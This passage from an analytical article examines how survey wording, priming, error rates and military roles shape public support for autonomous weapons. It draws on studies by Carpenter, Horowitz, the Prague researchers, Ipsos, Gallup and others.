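Millar and Moon took the second worry seriously and named it "Terminator Bias", but they thought that scenarios could make matters worse. They imagined asking people whether their government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Anyone who fears terrorism can answer, even though hardly anyone knows what a phased cyclotron is. In the same way, people who approve of autonomous weapons that protect sailors may only be approving of protecting sailors. Millar and Moon preferred a short description of the technology that doesn't mention a mission, and judged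 Carpenter's survey well designed for that reason. They objected less to Horowitz's premise that the weapons outperform every alternative, because it concerns the weapons themselves.

Another solution is to compare an autonomous weapon with one that differs only in having a human in control. Moon had tried something close to this in 2012 with Peter Danielson and Mike Van der Loos, asking people first about arming remote-controlled Predator drones and then about Predators that select their own targets. Participants who accepted the first for practical reasons, such as soldiers' safety, rejected the second on the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. They were clearly not objecting to weapons in general. The comparison is flawed because everyone answered in the same order and only the introduction to the remote-controlled drone mentioned keeping pilots out of danger.

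Millar and Moon also warned that a question can stir up emotions that affect the answer. In a 1998 experiment, psychologists showed some people a video of a bully beating a teenager and showed others abstract figures. The first group then wanted harsher punishment for a different person, whose negligence had caused an injury. A survey question that mentions terrorists or attacks on troops might also make people angry, and more willing to approve of any weapon used to retaliate. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a more recent cross-national study, makes a similar point about American experiments, which frequently use "terrorist" targets and may therefore inflate approval.

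Millar and Moon also worried about human-like descriptions. When Kate Darling asked people to crush a small bug-like robot with a mallet, they hesitated longer if she had first told them a story about it, such as that it had a name and liked to play. Millar and Moon feared that survey respondents might feel similar sympathy for a robot described as a protector or guardian. Critics of the phrase "killer robots" had worried instead that a human-like description would turn people against the machine. Carpenter found almost no difference when she tested that phrase in the campaign's name, which is a reason not to assume that the word "protect" has much effect by itself. Millar and Moon acknowledged that researchers still had to find out whether these biases matter in practice.

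### Can a survey change what people think is legal?

In 2016 Carpenter complained that leading questions give a false picture of opinion. She later argued that they can also change it. In *Questions of life and death* (2019), Nylen and Carpenter collected questions that pollsters had asked Americans about harsh interrogation and targeted killing since the attacks of September 2001. They picked out those that invited people to consider an illegal practice without explaining the law. A collection of questions cannot show how answering them affects people, so Carpenter and colleagues ran an experiment, which they published as *Breaking Bad?* (2020).

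They used Sagan and Valentino's scenario of an imaginary war with Iran, in which respondents choose between a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 US soldiers and an attack on an Iranian city that would kill about 100,000 civilians. Sagan and Valentino recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56% of Americans preferred the attack when it was nuclear, and 67% when it was conventional.

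Carpenter and her colleagues added a question about whether bombing civilians is legal, and varied whether it came before or after the scenario. People who answered it afterwards were much more likely to say, incorrectly, that it is legal, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. *Breaking Bad?* also reports that telling people the results of earlier surveys can increase support for war crimes.

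People may have assumed that researchers would not offer them a criminal option, or those who had just chosen the attack may have wanted to believe it was allowed. The mistake may not have lasted long after the questionnaire. The lesson also applies only loosely to autonomous weapons. The scenario could confuse people about the law on bombing civilians because that law is clear. When Horowitz ran his surveys, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, so there was much less settled law for his scenarios to confuse people about.

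Carpenter and the political scientist Alex Montgomery used the same imaginary war in a related study of 2,500 Americans. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* gives the results.

| How people answered | Support for the strike |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose between the strike and the ground war | 57% |
| After a question about the ethics of attacking civilians | 46% |
| In their own words, as if they were president | 34% |

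Asking one question about ethics first turned majority support for the strike into minority support. Carpenter and Montgomery concluded that Americans respect the laws of war when someone brings them up. But a question about ethics primes people, just as a sentence about protecting troops does, and Carpenter's rule in 2016 was not to prime people at all. The result fits Horowitz's view that people's answers depend on which considerations they have just encountered.

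When people answered freely, 34% chose the strike, but nearly half rejected both options and wanted to negotiate, withdraw or bomb only military targets. That leaves roughly a fifth who could have chosen the ground war, so the strike was still clearly more popular among those who accepted one of the two options. A survey on autonomous weapons that offers only approval and disapproval could also miss people whose view fits neither. The Open Roboethics initiative, to which Millar and Moon belong, let respondents to its 2015 international poll say that countries should develop the weapons but never use them.

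## How support changes with the facts and uses described

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has its own baseline poll, which describes the weapons but not how well they perform. The polling company Ipsos ran it online in three rounds, and the campaign commissioned the second and third.

| Round | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
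| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) gives the survey's wording. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Ipsos then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". The wording avoided the phrase "killer robots", but the introduction mentioned morality and left out any possible military benefit.

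When the 2018 results came out, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that public sentiment was "hardening". The five-point rise is weak evidence for that. Human Rights Watch noted that Ipsos had slightly revised the question since 2017, although Ipsos later wrote that all three rounds used the same text. Some national figures also moved further than opinion plausibly could in under two years. Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. The three countries that Ipsos added in 2018 do not explain the overall rise, because opposition there also averaged 61%.

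The majority is more dependable than the trend. In the latest round, opponents outnumbered supporters in every country except India, where 56% were in favour. (Ipsos cautions that its Indian sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the country as a whole.)

Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. Two thirds agreed that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% worried that the weapons would be "unaccountable", and 42% worried about technical failures. On these figures, better engineering would not satisfy most opponents. However, Ipsos did not ask anyone to choose between a machine and a human who kills more civilians by mistake, and a person who agrees that machines should not kill could still prefer the machine in that case.

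### American polls from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed the United States developing "AI-enabled autonomous weapons" for conflicts with other countries, and 39% were in favour. Horowitz had also asked about development in his baseline question ten years earlier, and found 48% opposed and 38% in favour. Ipsos asked about using the weapons, and found 45% of Americans opposed in 2017 and 52% in 2018. The samples and wording differ too much to establish a trend, but there is no sign that American opposition has collapsed as people have grown used to AI.

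Gallup then asked people to consider other nations developing the weapons first, and support rose to 53%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that American defence officials describe the AI race in much the same way. This supports Horowitz's claim that survey premises can resemble arguments people will hear. Unlike an error rate, this premise gives no information about the weapon and instead changes what might happen to a country that goes without one.

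Many people also distinguish between researching AI-controlled weapons and deploying them, which a question about development can hide. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In that poll, 49% supported researching such weapons but not deploying them, and only 21% favoured deployment. Someone in the first group could reasonably answer yes or no to Gallup's question about development.

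Pollsters began asking about limits on military uses of AI while the AI company Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over such limits on its systems. The most lopsided result is in *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI. ARI asked 2,200 people whether the US military should implement safeguards to prevent the use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight". Two thirds said definitely or probably yes, and 18% said no. The question is a poor measure of opinion on the weapons, because anyone who objected only to the surveillance had to say yes to both, and because "safeguards" is an easy word to agree with.

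### Error rates and a choice between two drones

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka designed the experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* to separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between a drone whose human pilot decides remotely which target to hit and a drone whose computer program decides. Both keep UN troops out of danger, and both carry a risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

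The researchers assigned people at random to one of five versions. A control group received no further information. The others also read about each drone's risk of misidentifying civilians, based on data from previous operations. Everyone then said which drone the commander should use.

Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios, which need some explaining. Odds compare the number of people who choose something with the number who don't. In the control group, 16 people chose the autonomous drone and 200 chose the piloted one, so the odds were 16/200, or 0.08. Among people who read that the two drones were equally risky, the numbers were 28 and 174, so the odds were 0.16. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, about 2.0. (These head counts, and the percentages below the first row of the table, follow from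 the published odds ratios and group sizes.)

| What people read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone | Odds ratio against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | |
| Equal for both drones | 14% | 2.0 |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 62% | 10.2 |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 67% | 1.2, not significant |

The share of people choosing the autonomous drone rose from 14% to 62%, making it about four and a half times as large. The odds ratio is higher, at 10, because it compares odds rather than shares. The shift is very large for a survey experiment, and it held up when the researchers analysed the data in other ways.

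The doubling in the second row is much less certain because it depends on about a dozen people. It lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded participants who had misremembered the stated risk, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the population. If it is real, the most likely explanation is that some people in the control group had assumed the autonomous drone would make more mistakes.

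A separate survey provides better evidence for that assumption. The researchers gave the control version to another 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risks. On average, respondents put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who guessed a lower relative risk for the autonomous drone were more likely to choose it, but even those who thought the two were about equally risky tended to prefer the piloted one.

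Expected errors therefore explain only part of the aversion. When the stated risks were equal, 86% still wanted a human to pick the target. Roughly half the sample gave up human control when it meant more civilian deaths, so they seem to have preferred it only when the risks were equal. About a third kept the piloted drone even when it was much more likely to hit the wrong people. They may have objected on principle or not believed the figures.

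The researchers also made participants who answered "neither" pick a drone. The 62% were therefore stating a preference between two ways of carrying out a strike, and some of them may have wanted no strike at all. The researchers go too far when they conclude that the public "will support" autonomous weapons if these prove more reliable at telling targets apart. A referendum on buying the weapons would raise questions about cost, escalation and the chance of a rival copying them, none of which participants had to consider in the story.

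### Reasons people volunteer and reasons they accept

Most people in the control group who chose the piloted drone cited mistakes as a reason. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." The word "yet" limits this objection to the machines of 2022. Another wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands", an objection that greater accuracy would not resolve.

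Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned accountability, although more than half of the opponents in the Ipsos survey had endorsed it as a concern. The surveys covered different countries and asked about different choices, but a good part of the gap probably comes from the method. People readily agree with a sensible concern that a pollster suggests, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. The Prague researchers found a similar pattern when they asked about accountability directly in a further survey. Of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, yet people who thought so were no less likely to choose it.

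One of the five versions tested accountability directly by telling people that the drones were equally risky and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. The treatment may have been weak, because people might already have assumed that somebody would be responsible.

The researchers also looked at human dignity. Some philosophers and campaigners base the case for a ban on it, arguing that a machine treats its victim as a data point. Of the 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other. But 41% thought that death by computer program was less ethical, so many people evidently share the campaigners' discomfort without accepting their argument about dignity.

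### Beyond the United States and beyond terrorists

Boko Haram is an easy enemy to dislike, and Americans may be unusual. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment again varied what people read about targeting risks, and also whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

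*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the Peace Research Center Prague's account, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. The identity of the enemy had no significant effect, which counts against the centre's own earlier suspicion that terrorist targets inflate approval in these experiments. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, so countries can have quite different levels of support even when they respond similarly to error rates.

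### Six military uses in nine countries

Attitudes also depend on the job an autonomous machine does. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch had Ipsos survey 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

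| Role of the AI | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Makes recommendations | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the least support to the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Removing the human lowered support much more when the machine could kill, so people were not reacting only to the word "AI" or to the idea of automation.

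Yet the average rating for that last system fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, although the researchers once give it as 3.5. Their statement about the United Kingdom makes sense only with 4.) An average slightly above 4 does not mean that most people approved, but these averages look far more permissive than the 61% opposition in the earlier Ipsos polls. The questions also differed. The 2026 item described a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on the battlefield, whereas the campaign's question left the mission open and mentioned moral implications. The war in Ukraine may also have changed opinions. No one asked both questions of the same people, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the wording.

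The researchers also asked whether people found lethal autonomy morally unacceptable. Across all six uses combined, the answers barely predicted support, with a standardized coefficient of −0.02. (Standardizing puts predictors on a common scale so their coefficients can be compared.) For the lethal autonomous system alone, the coefficient was −0.17. People who morally oppose killer robots do not generally object to an AI that reads satellite images. The researchers added the separate analysis after seeing the main result, and they expect an offensive weapon would have produced a stronger link.

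Belief in AI's benefits to society was a much better predictor, at 0.74 for the same lethal system. But people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, at 0.19. The researchers suggest that some people may fear AI because it is powerful and therefore want their own army to have it. That would fit Gallup's poll, where support jumps if rivals build the weapons first. Alternatively, some respondents may choose high numbers on every scale, which would push all the correlations upwards and make moral opposition look weaker than it is.

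### Shallow or reasoned?

Someone who rejects the autonomous drone, but prefers it after learning that it makes fewer mistakes, may never have had much of an opinion. They may have relied on the one number in the questionnaire because they had nothing else to go on. The results give this interpretation some support. A modest advantage in accuracy changed the preferences of almost half the sample, while a much larger one had no significant further effect. Someone who was carefully weighing human control against civilian lives ought to care how many lives were at stake.

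But the same pattern fits a reasoned opinion. If a person's main concern is that civilians should not die by mistake, any safety advantage makes the safer drone the better choice, and a larger advantage would not change that choice. The people who switched would then have corrected a factual assumption while keeping their values. The guesses of 55% and 37% and the reasons people wrote down are independent evidence that people made that assumption. And if any added sentence could shift opinions, the promise of accountable officers or the identity of the enemy might have done so too. Neither had a significant effect, and nor did the label in Carpenter's survey.

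Horowitz and Maxey offer a way to tell the two apart, since they expect an attitude's stability to depend on the reasoning behind it. In a 2020 draft, they named four types of reaction, including "moral instinct", an objection to machine killing in itself, and "moral outcome", an objection to its results. Only the "moral outcome" objection should weaken when people learn that the machines make fewer errors.

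Researchers could therefore record people's reasons first and give them the error rates afterwards. If the change is reasoned, it should come mainly from people who had objected to the consequences. The Prague researchers ran a partial version of this test in the wrong order, asking 836 of the participants about dignity a month after the main experiment. Their questions included whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People who cared more about dignity had generally been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but the link was no longer significant among those who had read that the piloted drone was riskier. It seems that even people who objected on principle often set their objections aside when civilian lives were at stake. They may have been making a considered trade-off, or they may not have held their principles very strongly.

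The researchers could also have used that second survey to check whether the change lasted, by asking again which drone people preferred. A shallow change should fade within weeks, while a reasoned one should last as long as people remember the error rates and believe them.

Another test would tell people about an irrelevant advantage, such as the autonomous drone being a newer model, with the same air of authority as the error rates. If that moved opinion nearly as much as the error rates did, people would be following cues. It would also help to let people hear the best reply to the error rates, such as that accuracy in past operations may not carry over to a new enemy who has learned to fool the software. People with a reasoned view might well change their minds again, but they should be able to explain which fact persuaded them.
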